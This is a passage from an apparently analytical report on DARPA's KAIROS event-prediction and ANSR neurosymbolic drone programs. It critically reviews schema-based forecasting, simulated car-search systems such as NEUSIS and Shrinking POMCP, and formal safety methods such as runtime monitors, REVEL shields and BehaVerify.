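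A later evaluation, Phase 2B, tested prediction more directly. As Bies, Tracey and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spanless Event Annotation for Corpus-Wide Complex Event Understanding*, it covered 15 incidents, three each from spills, riots, disease outbreaks, terrorist attacks and coups. The consortium collected about two dozen documents per incident in English, Spanish and Russian. It preferred reports written as events unfolded and avoided articles that summarized the whole story. The evaluators withheld some of the documents and checked whether the systems predicted events that appeared only in the withheld ones. This was a better test than asking whether a prediction sounded reasonable, because the hidden events had actually happened.

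Even annotators who had studied the documents closely did not fully agree on the events. Bies and colleagues measured an F-score of 0.75 between annotators, so a system could score well below 100% and still do as well as a person.

In May 2024 Bies and colleagues wrote that the evaluation results were not yet public. Chen and colleagues have since published the Phase 1 output and the human judgments on it, but their guide to the data gives no overall scores, and the release doesn't identify which team produced which output. *KAIROS Evaluation Software*, from NIST, the US standards agency that helped run the tests, can calculate scores from such data. A researcher could therefore work out how well the Phase 1 systems did as a group, but not how well RESIN did.

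Phase 1 results can't replace the missing results on hidden events, which are needed to determine how often KAIROS predictions came true, whether they were better than guessing the most common next step, and whether the systems improved during the program. Chang and colleagues included the Phase 2B incidents among their 34 events but reported plausibility, not how many hidden events CHRONOS predicted.

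### Schemas or a language model

An obvious alternative today is to give the articles to a large language model and ask what will happen next. The model would not need separate programs to extract, merge, order and match events, so it would avoid errors that multiply across those steps, though it might make other mistakes. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues tested this approach. The strongest baselines in Wang and colleagues' test were small networks and methods for completing graphs, and CHRONOS was not compared with any other system.

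The KAIROS test data can no longer settle the question because the Phase 2B incidents took place between 2010 and 2022. A language model trained in 2025 or 2026 was probably trained on reports of what happened after each one, including what the evaluators tried to hide, and could give the right answer from memory. A fair test would need new events. The evaluators would give both systems the same articles on the same day and score them against what happened next. The test should also include a language model that has the schema as well as the articles, since the schema might help as a checklist even if the older extraction software does not.

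There is no published evidence that schemas make a current language model's forecasts more accurate. The two approaches have also become less distinct. GPT-3 drafted the RESIN-11 schemas, a neural language model does most of the matching in CHRONOS, and Chang and colleagues expect language models to play a more direct part in future predictions.

The case for schemas rests more on being able to trace a prediction to its sources. A language model's explanation of a forecast may not describe what produced the forecast. Chang and colleagues cite research that found this problem in explanations from earlier models. They claim that CHRONOS's explanations are guaranteed to be faithful, because the software makes each prediction by following the steps it displays. If an analyst removes the matches behind a prediction, the rule no longer produces it.

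That guarantee is only that the matched sentences and the rule led to the prediction. The sentences may not support it. In the Mauritius example, a report that other countries were helping is evidence of a response to the spill, but not of learning lessons. The part about learning lessons came from whoever put the AND label in the schema. The neural classifier that matched the sentence to a step outputs a score but no reason. The trail is useful because an analyst can check every link in it, but the analyst still has to do that checking.

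RESIN-11's results are also less fully traceable. Each matched event can be traced to its source articles, but two neural networks determine whether to add a missing event, and the reason can't be read from their weights.

### What became of the tools

A system's output is hard to check when it is too large to read. Chang and colleagues reported that the program's evaluators often commented on the concision and clarity of the output, because a graph could contain hundreds of events, entities and relations. They eventually combined diagrams with a written outline. *RESIN-EDITOR* (2023) describes a later tool from the RESIN line of work that displays the filled schema and lets the user edit it. The tool places every extracted event somewhere in the schema's hierarchy, attaching it to a broader step if necessary.

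The RESIN teams released their software for anyone to inspect and run, and the Linguistic Data Consortium is publishing the test data in stages. *KAIROS Phase 2 Quizlet* (Chen, 2025), for example, contains the small practice tasks that teams used to try out single components before a full evaluation. In 2024, Chang and colleagues still called CHRONOS an emerging application and listed obstacles to deploying it.

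### Misleading analysts and watching people

A system that fills gaps in the news can mislead an analyst, particularly when predictions sit beside reported events in the same diagram. CHRONOS marks each event as matched, unmatched or predicted, but a mistaken match still looks like a reported event. The greatest risk is to the people named. In the tests of CHRONOS, the predicted events were usually plausible but the participants often weren't, and a false prediction that a particular person will commit an attack does far more harm than a vague prediction of an arrest.

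Bias can make this worse. Du and colleagues used GPT-3 to draft schemas for terrorist attacks, and they cite research finding that large language models associate Muslims with violence. They say careful human curators can reduce the problem. Wen and colleagues warn that accuracy may be lower for groups poorly represented in the training data. Neither team measured how its errors differed between groups.

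The software could also be used for surveillance. RESIN-11 includes a schema for civil unrest, and its extraction software connects mentions of the same person across articles, languages and video. Du and colleagues wrote that event prediction was "particularly helpful for us to analyze and predict the public opinion", a use that an authoritarian government would also value.

Both RESIN teams replied that proper use depends on obtaining the documents legally and ethically. They cited benefits such as monitoring disease outbreaks and responding to disasters, and said that open-source release would let the public audit the software. The benefits are real, but the condition on how documents are obtained does little to protect protesters, because newspapers publish their names legally and the harm comes from combining the reports into a record of who went where and with whom. Open code lets critics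 look for errors, but it also gives the tools to anyone who wants to watch a protest movement.

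## ANSR: an unaided drone search mission

KAIROS software worked on news that reporters had already gathered. In ANSR, DARPA wanted software to also gather the information, by flying a drone over a city and choosing where to look. An analyst can check a doubtful prediction before acting on it, but a drone can crash if its software misjudges the distance to a wall.

In its solicitation of 1 June 2022, DARPA traced the weaknesses of learned models to two causes. The models can't take in background knowledge about a situation, and they treat each set of data as unrelated to the others, although real observations often share an underlying cause. For example, a person who sees a car drive behind a building expects it to come out on the other side, but a network that processes each video frame separately doesn't predict this. DARPA based its hypothesis about hybrid systems on their ability to use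 this kind of knowledge.

DARPA sketched one way to build such a system. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to fit the data, but this training program would alternate between adjusting the weights and searching for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or small programs, that reproduces the same data. It would stop when the symbolic description no longer changed. In use, the system would go back and forth between the network and the symbols until its answer agreed with both. The digit-adding program is much simpler, because in use it applies its rule to whatever digits the network reads. DARPA called the sketch "notional" and left teams free to choose other designs.

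### The mission

When DARPA wrote the solicitation, soldiers flew surveillance drones by remote control and watched the video. They had to tell enemies from civilians, work out what people were doing, decide where to look next, and keep the drone hidden and safe. In ANSR's test mission, a soldier would only mark an area on a map. The drone would then search a dense, busy urban area unaided and build a common operating picture, the military's term for a shared, continually updated map of who and what is where. It would distinguish friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles and show which routes were safe.

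DARPA also wanted the drone to carry an "effects payload" to shorten the time between spotting something and acting on it. Military writers use "effects" for weapons and other means of acting on a target, such as jamming. A human supervisor would have to approve any use of the payload, but carrying one still makes a false report more dangerous, because the supervisor may approve an action against the wrong car.

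The mission connects the program's four technical areas. The algorithm teams work on perception, planning and control. The assurance teams identify the situations where the system provably meets its specification and estimate the risk in the others. The platform team supplies the simulator, practice tasks and drone, and the evaluator tests both the individual parts and the complete system.

DARPA planned to build up to the full mission in three phases:

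1. In phase 1 (18 months), teams would test the parts separately in simulation. One experiment would cover flying decisions, with the software receiving perfect information about what was in view. In another, a person would guide the drone safely while the software recognized objects and activities. A third would supply both and test only how the software built the common picture.
2. In phase 2 (15 months), teams would join the parts and run whole missions.
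3. In phase 3 (15 months), they would fly live exercises at military sites, with reviews afterwards and feedback from soldiers.

Testing the parts separately makes it easier to find the source of a failure. But it can't reveal failures that occur only when the parts work together, such as when the planner flies the drone past a car too fast for the camera to identify it.

### What the targets mean

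DARPA aimed for a tenfold improvement over existing baselines. Its reference system was a remotely piloted drone with the best machine learning then available. DARPA expected this system to recognize objects with about 60% accuracy and activities, such as loading a truck, with 30 to 40% accuracy or less.

A system that is right 60% of the time cannot become ten times as accurate, but it could make a tenth as many errors, which would mean 96% accuracy. The tenfold target makes more obvious sense for other things DARPA planned to measure, such as the human effort a mission takes or the time from sighting to action.

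The second target was for robustness. The evaluators would alter the scenes used in training and measure how much performance fell, and DARPA wanted the loss to stay below 5%. A poor system can easily pass this test. For example, if it found 20% of the targets in the original scenes and 19.5% in the altered ones, its loss would be only 2.5%. The robustness target therefore means little unless the same system also meets the performance target.

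### Teams and money

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists the teams. Eight organizations would develop algorithms: the University of California's Los Angeles and Berkeley campuses, the University of Central Florida, Carnegie Mellon University, Vanderbilt University, Monash University in Australia, the research institute SRI International and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace. SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins would also work on assurance. Systems & Technology Research (STR), an American defense contractor, would build the platform, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would evaluate the results.

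ANSR's budget rose from $9.62 million in fiscal year 2023 to $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million in 2026, according to figures Forecast International took from Pentagon documents. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* gives the institute's share as $5.4 million. SRI used the money to develop TrinityNS, a framework that combines large pretrained neural models with logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules.

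### A simulated neighborhood

STR and Microsoft built a simulator called HAMERITT (Hybrid AI Mission Environment for Rapid Training and Testing) for the teams to fly in before the live exercises. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes it. HAMERITT extends AirSim, Microsoft's open-source drone simulator, and draws its scenes with Unreal Engine, which is widely used for video games. The aim was to move the software later to a small physical quadcopter such as ModalAI's Sentinel.

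Most simulators supply only what a drone's sensors would record. HAMERITT also supplies a mission description in symbols, with three kinds of constraint:

- An area of interest marks where the target should be. The drone may leave it.
- A keep-out zone is strictly off limits, and a flight path that crosses one breaks the rules. Some zones apply only at certain times. A scenario can close a street just as the target drives along it, which forces the drone to catch the car elsewhere.
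- A set of prior probabilities gives the chance that the target is in each part of the area.

The description can also include a target's surroundings. Suppose a drone searching a square mile sees several blue Chevrolet Impalas. HAMERITT can specify that the target has a white, one-door garage on its right, meaning about 270 degrees counterclockwise from the direction the car faces. The symbols narrow the choice, but they depend on the same neural perception, because the camera software still has to recognize the garage and determine which way the car is pointing.

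To support phase 1's separate tests, one simulator mode reports a target's true position whenever it is in a drone camera's view, so a team can train its flying software alone. In another mode, an ordinary path planner flies the drone along safe routes that are certain to pass the targets, so a team can train its perception software alone.

For the program's first evaluation, HAMERITT produced more than 9,000 variations of two tasks, searching an area and searching along a route. The variations differed in weather, wind, foliage, camera noise, and the drone's altitude and path. The setting was a suburban neighborhood, which is easier than the dense city in the solicitation. Keno and colleagues planned to add a denser city later, along with tasks in which the drone would follow a target or avoid something. They also planned to make the flight physics more realistic before live tests.

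### NEUSIS: from a camera image to a search plan

The most detailed published result from an ANSR team comes from Monash. *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2024) describes a system that must locate cars that match requests such as "find a red SUV". The system's three parts are GRiD, the world model and SNaC.

GRiD handles perception. It uses a large language model to turn the request into a short Python program that calls a set of tools. For a red SUV, the program might find all the cars in the picture, classify each one's type and color, outline those that match, track them from frame to frame, and convert their image positions into ground positions. Most of the tools are neural models, but the tracking and the conversion to ground positions use explicit calculations. GRiD stores the programs and reuses them for similar requests.

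GRiD locates a car on the ground by taking the drone's depth reading for every pixel within the car's outline, turning the readings into points in space and averaging them. A simpler method uses only the depth reading at the center pixel of a box drawn around the car. If a branch blocks the view of the car at that pixel, this method puts the car where the branch is.

The world model is an explicit record of the system's estimates of its surroundings. It starts with a map of walls, trees and roads and with the prior probabilities from the mission description. As reports arrive from GRiD, it applies physical rules, for example to reject a car that appears to be inside a wall or high above the ground. It then combines repeated sightings of the same car.

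The world model gives less weight to more uncertain sightings. Suppose one sighting puts a car 10 meters east of a lamppost, with a typical error of 1 meter, and a more distant one puts it 15 meters east, with a typical error of 2 meters. If the errors are independent, the usual statistical method weights each sighting by one over its squared error, here 1 and 0.25, and gives (10 + 0.25 × 15) / 1.25 = 11 meters, compared with a plain average of 12.5 meters. The world model also keeps probabilities for the car's type and color, and reports a match once its probability passes a threshold.

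SNaC plans the flight at three levels. At the top, a general-purpose constraint solver chooses which areas to visit, in what order and for how long, based on the size of each area, the distances between them and the chance that each contains a target. The middle level finds a short path to the next area, avoiding obstacles and keep-out zones. At the lowest level, SNaC divides the area into a grid and repeatedly sends the drone to the nearest unvisited point.

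The order of visits matters because there isn't time to search everywhere. For example, if two areas each take 30 seconds to reach and 150 seconds to search, a drone on a five-minute mission can search all of one and 60% of the other. If the chance of a target is 0.6 in the first area and 0.3 in the second, the drone can expect to find 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.78 targets by starting with the first, and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66 by starting with the second.

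### The test and its results

Cai and colleagues tested NEUSIS in HAMERITT's neighborhood, with a search area of 500 by 500 meters and a limit of five minutes per mission. The targets were sedans and SUVs, each in one of eight colors. Some scenarios took place at night or in snow, fog or falling leaves, and some included decoys, such as a car of the right type and color outside the area of interest. A target counted as found if the system reported it within 5 meters of its true position.

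The baseline combined two existing tools originally chosen for the ANSR program. YOLO-World, a neural model, finds objects in images from a text description. Fields2Cover, written for farm vehicles, plans routes that cover an area completely. The researchers then replaced one part at a time. The table shows the average share of targets found and the F1 score of the reports at the end of each mission. False reports lower the F1 score but not the share found.

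| Planner | Perception | World model | Targets found | F1 of final reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | no | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| SNaC | YOLO-World | no | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | no | 36.2% | 24.4% |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | yes | 36.3% | 30.6% |
| SNaC | GRiD | no | 40.3% | 41.3% |
| SNaC | GRiD | yes | 61.8% | 52.1% |

NEUSIS found about twice as many targets as the baseline. The new planner alone added only 2 percentage points, the new perception alone added 7, and the two together added 11.

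The world model barely changed the share of targets found with the farm planner, Fields2Cover, but raised it by 21.5 percentage points with SNaC. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the planners' routes. Fields2Cover sweeps back and forth, while SNaC's less regular path shows each car from more directions, which gives the world model more evidence to combine.

A separate test in the same study complicates that explanation. With only the physical rules switched on and no combining of sightings, the world model found 59.8% of the targets, which accounts for 19.5 points of the 21.5-point gain. Adding a plain average of the sightings lowered the figure to 58.3%, and weighting them by uncertainty raised it to 61.8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the rules that correct positions and throw out impossible detections. SNaC's varied routes may help mainly by producing more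 detections for those rules to filter, but the researchers didn't test this.

In similar tests of the planner, the simulator reported every target that came within 25 meters of the drone, so perception couldn't fail. Searching the areas in random order with Fields2Cover found 20.8% of the targets. Choosing the order from the prior probabilities raised this to 43.8%, the constraint solver raised it to 53.5%, and the new method of searching within an area added only one more percentage point. A symbolic planner is good at using the probabilities because they are already explicit numbers. In a real search, someone would have to supply them, and the planner would do worse if they were wrong.

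Most of the improvement in perception had little to do with symbols. An early version of GRiD located cars by the centers of their bounding boxes and scored an F1 of 5.4%, about as low as YOLO-World with the same planner. Using each car's whole outline raised the score to 25.3%, and newer neural models and classifiers trained to recognize car types and colors raised it to 41.3%. YOLO-World doesn't produce outlines, so the baseline used box centers throughout and might have scored much higher with an added program to outline the cars. The researchers also never tested the system without the code the language model generated, so that code's contribution is unknown.

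### What the comparison leaves open

The baseline is also a hybrid, because its neural detector feeds an explicit planner. The experiment therefore showed that one hybrid beat a simpler one. It didn't include a purely neural system, so it can't show that symbolic structure beats deep learning alone. Cai and colleagues didn't test a single large model controlling the whole mission, but they argue, perhaps rightly, that it would need too much training data and would be hard to interpret when it failed.

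The test also gave NEUSIS's world model an exact map of walls, trees and other static objects from the simulator, which a real drone would rarely have. The rules that produced most of the world model's gain rely on that map. In a damaged city, a rule that rejects cars inside walls would also reject a real car parked where a wall used to stand. The researchers acknowledge that the system depends on accurate positions, maps and depth data and that they tested it only in simulation.

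Even with these advantages, NEUSIS missed 38% of the targets, and about 40% of its final reports pointed to the wrong car or the wrong place. The share of targets found doesn't reflect these false reports, because a target counts as found after one correct report. YOLO-World found 30% of the targets by that measure, though almost all its final reports were wrong.

The study's search times are even harder to interpret. NEUSIS took an average of 139 seconds to find the third target but only 135 to find the fourth. This is possible because each average covers only the missions in which the system found that many targets, and those were probably the easier ones. The researchers say that search times are comparable only between systems with the same success rate. They give no margins of error for any of the results.

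The study is also only loosely relevant to DARPA's hypothesis about deep integration. NEUSIS passes information from neural models to symbolic ones, and the symbolic planner influences what the camera captures next. But the symbolic models never change the neural networks' weights, and the parts weren't trained together. NEUSIS is closer to the digit-adding program than to the system DARPA outlined.

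### Shrinking POMCP: planning under uncertainty

A second team, from Vanderbilt, SRI and the University of Szeged in Hungary, focused on the planner. *Shrinking POMCP* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) treats the search as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions by someone who can't see the full situation. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, how each action changes the state, what the decision-maker can observe, and the reward for each outcome.

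Here a state consists of the drone's position and the positions of all the targets. The map is 400 by 400 meters, divided into 400 cells of 20 by 20 meters, and an action is a move to the cell to the north, south, east or west. The targets' positions are unknown, so the software keeps a probability for each cell and updates it with Bayes' rule. For example, a cell might have a 10% chance of containing a car, and the camera might have an 80% chance of detecting a car there. If the drone flies over and the camera detects no car, the chance that the cell contains one falls to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 2%.

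The planner receives a reward of 1 for finding a target and a smaller reward the first time it enters each cell. The smaller reward is proportional to the cell's probability, so the planner is rewarded for exploring likely places even when they turn out to be empty. A setting called α determines the weight given to exploration.

Calculating the best plan exactly would take far too long, so the planner uses an established method called POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning). For each decision, it runs 3,000 imaginary searches. Each one starts by guessing where the targets are, according to the current probabilities, and then tries a sequence of moves. To choose which move to try next, the planner calculates this score for each move a from the current belief b:

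Q(b,a) + c √(ln N(b) / N(b,a))

Q is the average reward from that move so far, N(b) is the number of times the planner has reached this point in its simulated searches, N(b,a) is the number of times it chose that move there, and c is a constant, set to √2. Suppose the planner has reached this point 100 times. North has an average reward of 0.5 from 60 tries and east has 0.4 from 10 tries. North scores 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.89 and east scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the planner tries east. The formula favors moves that have done well but keeps testing ones it has rarely tried.

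Standard POMCP plans again after every move. If much of the map has a low probability, each new set of guesses may favor a different direction, and the drone can hover between them. The new method follows the best sequence of moves in the search tree and plans again only when it reaches a cell whose probability exceeds a threshold or the sequence reaches a maximum length. The name refers to the decision space, which shrinks because the planner concentrates on moves that lead to such cells.

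Zhang and colleagues first tested Shrinking POMCP in a simple two-dimensional simulator against standard POMCP, a back-and-forth "lawnmower" search and a greedy method that always moves to the most promising neighboring cell. They counted the decisions each method needed to find all the targets, up to a limit of 100. Shrinking POMCP needed the fewest, and with its best settings it averaged 5.7 decisions when the target was equally likely to be anywhere, 11.3 when the probability distribution had one peak, and 3.0 when it had three.

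The paper's summary describes improvements in "search times", but the number of decisions doesn't measure time. A drone that crosses 12 cells one at a time makes 12 decisions, while a drone that takes the same route in sequences of four makes three. The second drone flies just as far and may save only some computing time. Shrinking POMCP was therefore likely to do well on this measure whether or not it found targets sooner. Comparing seconds or distance flown would have been more informative.

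The results also depended heavily on the settings. The best combination for three peaks, which strongly rewards exploration, averaged 22.7 decisions when the probability was spread evenly, four times as many as the best combination for an even spread. With one peak, the nine combinations averaged between 11.3 and 17.2 decisions, each with a standard error of about 5, which is too large to tell them apart reliably. An operator would have to know what kind of uncertainty to expect before choosing the settings.

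In HAMERITT's three-dimensional simulator, the team used measures closer to the mission, namely how complete and accurate the common operating picture was and how long a change in a target took to appear in it. The full system did better than the baseline on all three. On average, 81% of its reports were correct, compared with 57% for the baseline.

This comparison doesn't isolate the planner's effect either. The baseline combined a lawnmower search with YOLO-World, while the full system used perception software from SRI that finds objects and then uses a neural model trained on pictures and text to identify their attributes and relations. Better perception could explain much of the gain in accuracy. The planner is more likely to have affected completeness and delay, but no run combined the new planner with YOLO-World, or the lawnmower search with SRI's software.

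### How far the results are from the targets

Neither team reported a direct test of DARPA's two targets. Whether NEUSIS came near a tenfold improvement depends on the measure. It found roughly twice the share of targets that its baseline did, and missed 38% rather than 70%. Its F1 score was almost twelve times the baseline's, but only because the baseline's was so low, at 4.4%. In Shrinking POMCP's test, the share of wrong reports fell by a bit more than half, from 43% to 19%. DARPA's point of comparison was a remotely piloted drone, which neither study included.

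The published figures don't show how robust the systems are. Both teams flew in varied conditions, but neither compared results in the original scenes with results in altered ones, so the loss can't be checked against the 5% limit. Both tests took place in a suburban neighborhood with cars as targets. They didn't include recognizing what people are doing or telling fighters from civilians, which are probably the hardest and most consequential parts of DARPA's mission.

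### Later work and the program's status

Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues have since worked on a similar problem in *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026). They control a simulated drone with logical rules, which let it revise its plan when a task fails. They write that its decisions are "guaranteed to be correct and explainable" because they follow from commonsense reasoning, but the decisions can still be wrong if the rules or the information given to them are wrong.

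*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) presents a system that chooses places for a drone to land. Its rules reject any place too close to a person or an obstacle. When the mission changes from a normal landing to an emergency, only the weights used to rank the remaining places change, so an operator can see that the safety rules still apply. The example uses a single simulated skateboard park, which illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how often the system works.

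Searching by drone, the problem ANSR started with, remains hard even in simulation. *ESARBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for and rescue people with simulated drones, reports baseline results that "underscore the profound difficulty" of the task.

ANSR should be close to its end. DARPA asked teams to budget for a start on 5 January 2023, and the three phases add up to 48 months. On that schedule, phase 2 ended in October 2025 and phase 3, which includes the live exercises, runs until early January 2027. The program's budget dropped to $4 million in 2026. Forecast International attributes the drop partly to a reorganization of DARPA's budget and partly, it thinks, to the program being nearly complete. That amount seems small for a year that was supposed to include live flights, but it isn't enough to tell whether DARPA cut them back.

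DARPA required each team to submit a final report after every phase, so the agency probably has a good deal of evidence. It doesn't appear to have published results from phases 2 and 3, the outcome of a live exercise, or the findings of the Johns Hopkins evaluators. The program's page, *ANSR*, still describes what hybrid systems are expected to do and gives no measurements.

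## ANSR: proving that a hybrid system stays within its limits

The tests of NEUSIS and Shrinking POMCP measured how well simulated drones found cars. They can't prove that a drone will never hit a building, because a drone that flies 1,000 simulated missions without a collision may still crash in a situation the tests didn't include. ANSR's assurance teams had the job of ruling out such failures.

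### What the assurance teams had to deliver

In the ANSR solicitation, DARPA asked these teams to first translate a hybrid system into a form that formal methods can analyze. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written specification, needs a precise model, but a hybrid drone may combine neural network weights, equations of flight and hand-written rules. The teams would then search for the "assured region", the set of situations in which the specification provably holds. They would estimate the risk in the "regions of no-assurance" outside it so that operators knew what they were accepting.

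An assured region is useful only if it covers what the mission requires. DARPA therefore wanted the region to be as large as possible relative to the "expected mission region", and let teams enlarge it by changing either the specification or the system. DARPA also listed changes in specifications as a difficulty, since a proof for one mission might not hold for the next.

DARPA had expected to make at most two assurance awards, but four organizations ended up working on assurance. All four were also developing algorithms, which made it more important that the Johns Hopkins evaluators try to disprove their claims.

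When DARPA announced the teams, program manager Alvaro Velasquez described trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task". Formal proof can't supply all of that confidence, because it applies only to what somebody has specified.

### A drone approaching a wall

A simple example shows what an assured region is. Suppose a neural network chooses a drone's speed ten times a second as the drone flies toward a wall. The drone can brake at 5 m/s². Before each choice takes effect, a small program called a monitor checks whether the drone could still stop in time. The drone may fly for another 0.1 seconds before it starts to brake, so at speed v it needs this many meters:

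0.1v + v²/(2 × 5)

At 10 m/s, it needs 1 m for the delay and 10 m for braking, or 11 m in total. If the wall is 12 m away, the monitor permits the network's choice. If the network chooses 11 m/s instead, the drone would need 1.1 + 12.1 = 13.2 m. The monitor rejects that choice, and a simple fallback rule applies the brakes. (The example treats the change of speed as instant.)

The monitor has to act before the drone is too close to the wall to stop. Braking from 11 m/s takes 12.1 m, so a drone flying at that speed 12 m from the wall will crash. To prevent this, at 11 m/s the monitor hands control to the fallback at the first check that finds the wall less than 13.2 m away, when at least 12.1 m remains.

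The assured region contains every combination of speed and distance that passes the check. The proof depends only on the monitor, the fallback and the drone's braking, so it would still hold if engineers replaced the network with a much worse one.

The region may still be too small for the mission. With a wall 10 m ahead, the drone can fly at no more than about 9.5 m/s, and flying at 15 m/s requires 24 m of clear space. Better brakes or a weaker specification would enlarge the region. For example, if the drone may touch a wall at up to 2 m/s, it needs 10.6 m of clear space at 10 m/s instead of 11 m.

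The proof is correct but assumes an accurate distance measurement, so the guarantee fails if the drone misjudges the distance. Suppose its depth sensor reads 12 m when the wall is 10 m away. The monitor then permits 10 m/s, and the drone hits the wall at about 3 m/s even if it brakes at the next opportunity.

### Training a network behind a proved policy

In the wall example, one formula defines the safe fallback. For harder problems, somebody has to find a good fallback, and a cautious one can prevent the network from learning much. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) offered a way around this problem. The paper reported the vehicle-control result that DARPA cited as grounds for confidence in hybrid systems.

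Their method, REVEL, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and REVEL combines two policies. The neural policy f acts normally, while the symbolic policy g, called the shield, takes over when f might be unsafe:

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, otherwise g(s)

Here s is the current state, and P#(s, f(s)) is the set of all states that could follow the network's action in the worst case. The set φ must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and no worst-case step under the shield may lead out of it. REVEL allows the network's action if it can lead only to states in φ. Otherwise the shield acts, which also keeps the system in φ. Because the system starts in φ and never leaves it, it can never reach an unsafe state.

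REVEL never has to prove anything about the network itself. This matters because the best verification tools of the time failed to verify any of the networks in the study within half an hour.

Training starts with a shield that a person has written and repeats this cycle:

1. **Lift.** REVEL trains a network to imitate the current shield, and uses it as the neural policy.
2. **Update.** Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the network. The shield and φ stay the same, so the system remains safe while it learns.
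3. **Project.** REVEL searches for a new shield that behaves as much as possible like the improved system. It divides the states into regions and fits a simple linear rule to each, keeping only rules that it can prove safe. It then calculates a new φ.

The shield improves along with the network, so it interferes less with good actions. In an adaptive cruise control test, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The car slowed down first with a fixed shield, but with REVEL it closed the gap faster and braked later, still without a crash.

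Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL on ten small control problems with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, and CPO, which takes a safety cost into account. DDPG and CPO both broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten problems. For six of the problems, the table gives the average number of violations per training run and the share of REVEL's training time spent updating the shield.

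| Problem | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL time spent on the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5% |
| Obstacle, second version | 96 | 118.6 | 83.2% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 673 | 4.9% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |

REVEL's proofs ruled out violations on all ten problems, provided that the real behavior stayed within the worst-case model. Enforcing safety did little to reduce performance. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven problems, and it beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four, two of them by a wide margin. However, enforcing safety added computing time. On the two-dimensional noisy road, the network updates took about 16 minutes and the shield updates about seven hours.

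These 2020 results come from small problems and comparisons with algorithms that were already a few years old. They support a narrower claim than the one DARPA makes about new environments. In the main experiments, Anderson and colleagues measured safety in environments they had already modeled by hand, and they named the fixed worst-case model as a limitation.

### Behavior trees

A drone on a search mission also has to decide when to look for a car, when to change course and when to land. Many robot designers organize such decisions in a behavior tree, a type of controller that game developers created for computer-controlled characters. Vanderbilt's published assurance work concentrates on these trees. A simple one for a drone might look like this:

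- Try these in order until one succeeds or is under way:
  - If the battery is low, land.
  - If the drone has reached its target, choose a new target.
  - Move toward the target.

The program runs the tree from the top each time it receives a signal called a tick. Every node returns success, failure or "running". A *selector* node, such as the top one here, runs its branches in order until one returns success or running. A *sequence* node runs its branches in order until one returns failure or running, so the drone lands only if the battery check succeeds. An engineer can read the priorities from the order of the branches and change one branch without rewriting the others.

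Readable trees can still contain mistakes, because the branches interact with each other and with the surroundings over many ticks. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks for them. The user writes the tree, a simple model of the surroundings, and the properties that should hold. BehaVerify translates these for nuXmv, a model checker (a program that accounts for every state the model can reach). For each property, nuXmv either confirms that it holds or returns a counterexample, a series of steps that ends in a violation.

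A small change in the wording of a property can change whether it is true. One of the examples is a drone that moves in a random direction at each time step. The property "the drone always eventually reaches its goal" is false, because the drone could fly north and south forever. "The drone can always still reach its goal" is true, because a path to the goal exists from every square. Someone who meant the first property but wrote the second would get a valid proof even though the drone might never arrive.

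Serbinowska and colleagues also had to keep the models small. A direct translation treats each visit to a node as a separate step, so a single tick of a large tree takes hundreds of steps. BehaVerify instead calculates the combined effect of a whole tick and passes it to nuXmv as one step. In a test with 263 nodes, this cut the time to check one type of property from 53 seconds to 0.11. At 519 nodes, the direct translation exceeded a five-minute limit, while the one-step version handled 2,055 nodes in 2.2 seconds.

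An earlier paper from the project, *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024), reported that BehaVerify checked a tree of 20,000 nodes in the time another tool took to check one of 200. The tools differ in more than their translation, so the later test is better evidence that the compression works.

The size of the compressed model depends more on its variables and the values they can take than on the number of nodes in the tree. For example, a drone and a goal on a 20 by 20 grid have 160,000 possible combinations of positions, whether the tree has ten nodes or a thousand.

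### A neural network inside the tree

A tree becomes neurosymbolic when one of its actions comes from a neural network. Serbinowska and colleagues tested this with a drone on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles, where a network replaced the usual path-finding program. The network received the positions of the drone and the goal as four whole numbers and chose one of four directions or no move.

The network takes four numbers as input, each with ten possible values, so there are 10,000 possible inputs. BehaVerify ran the network on all of them and recorded its choices in a table, which became part of the model. The proof is therefore exact for that network, and the network's size has almost no effect on the model checker.

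The researchers trained two networks. The first got every training example right and the second got 99.95% right. nuXmv proved that neither would fly the drone into an obstacle. It also proved that the first would always reach any goal that wasn't itself an obstacle, but found a counterexample for the second, which repeatedly selected no movement and left the drone stuck. Measuring accuracy on separate decisions would not have revealed this failure, because it appears only when the network, the tree and the surroundings interact over time.

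The table works because there are so few possible inputs. A 100 by 100 grid would need 100 million rows. A table for camera images would be impractical, since even a 100 by 100 pixel image with 256 shades of gray has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions. BehaVerify has other modes that represent a network's layers directly, but the published tests didn't use them. In this test, the network planned a route using the correct positions, which the model supplied.

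### Monitors in flight

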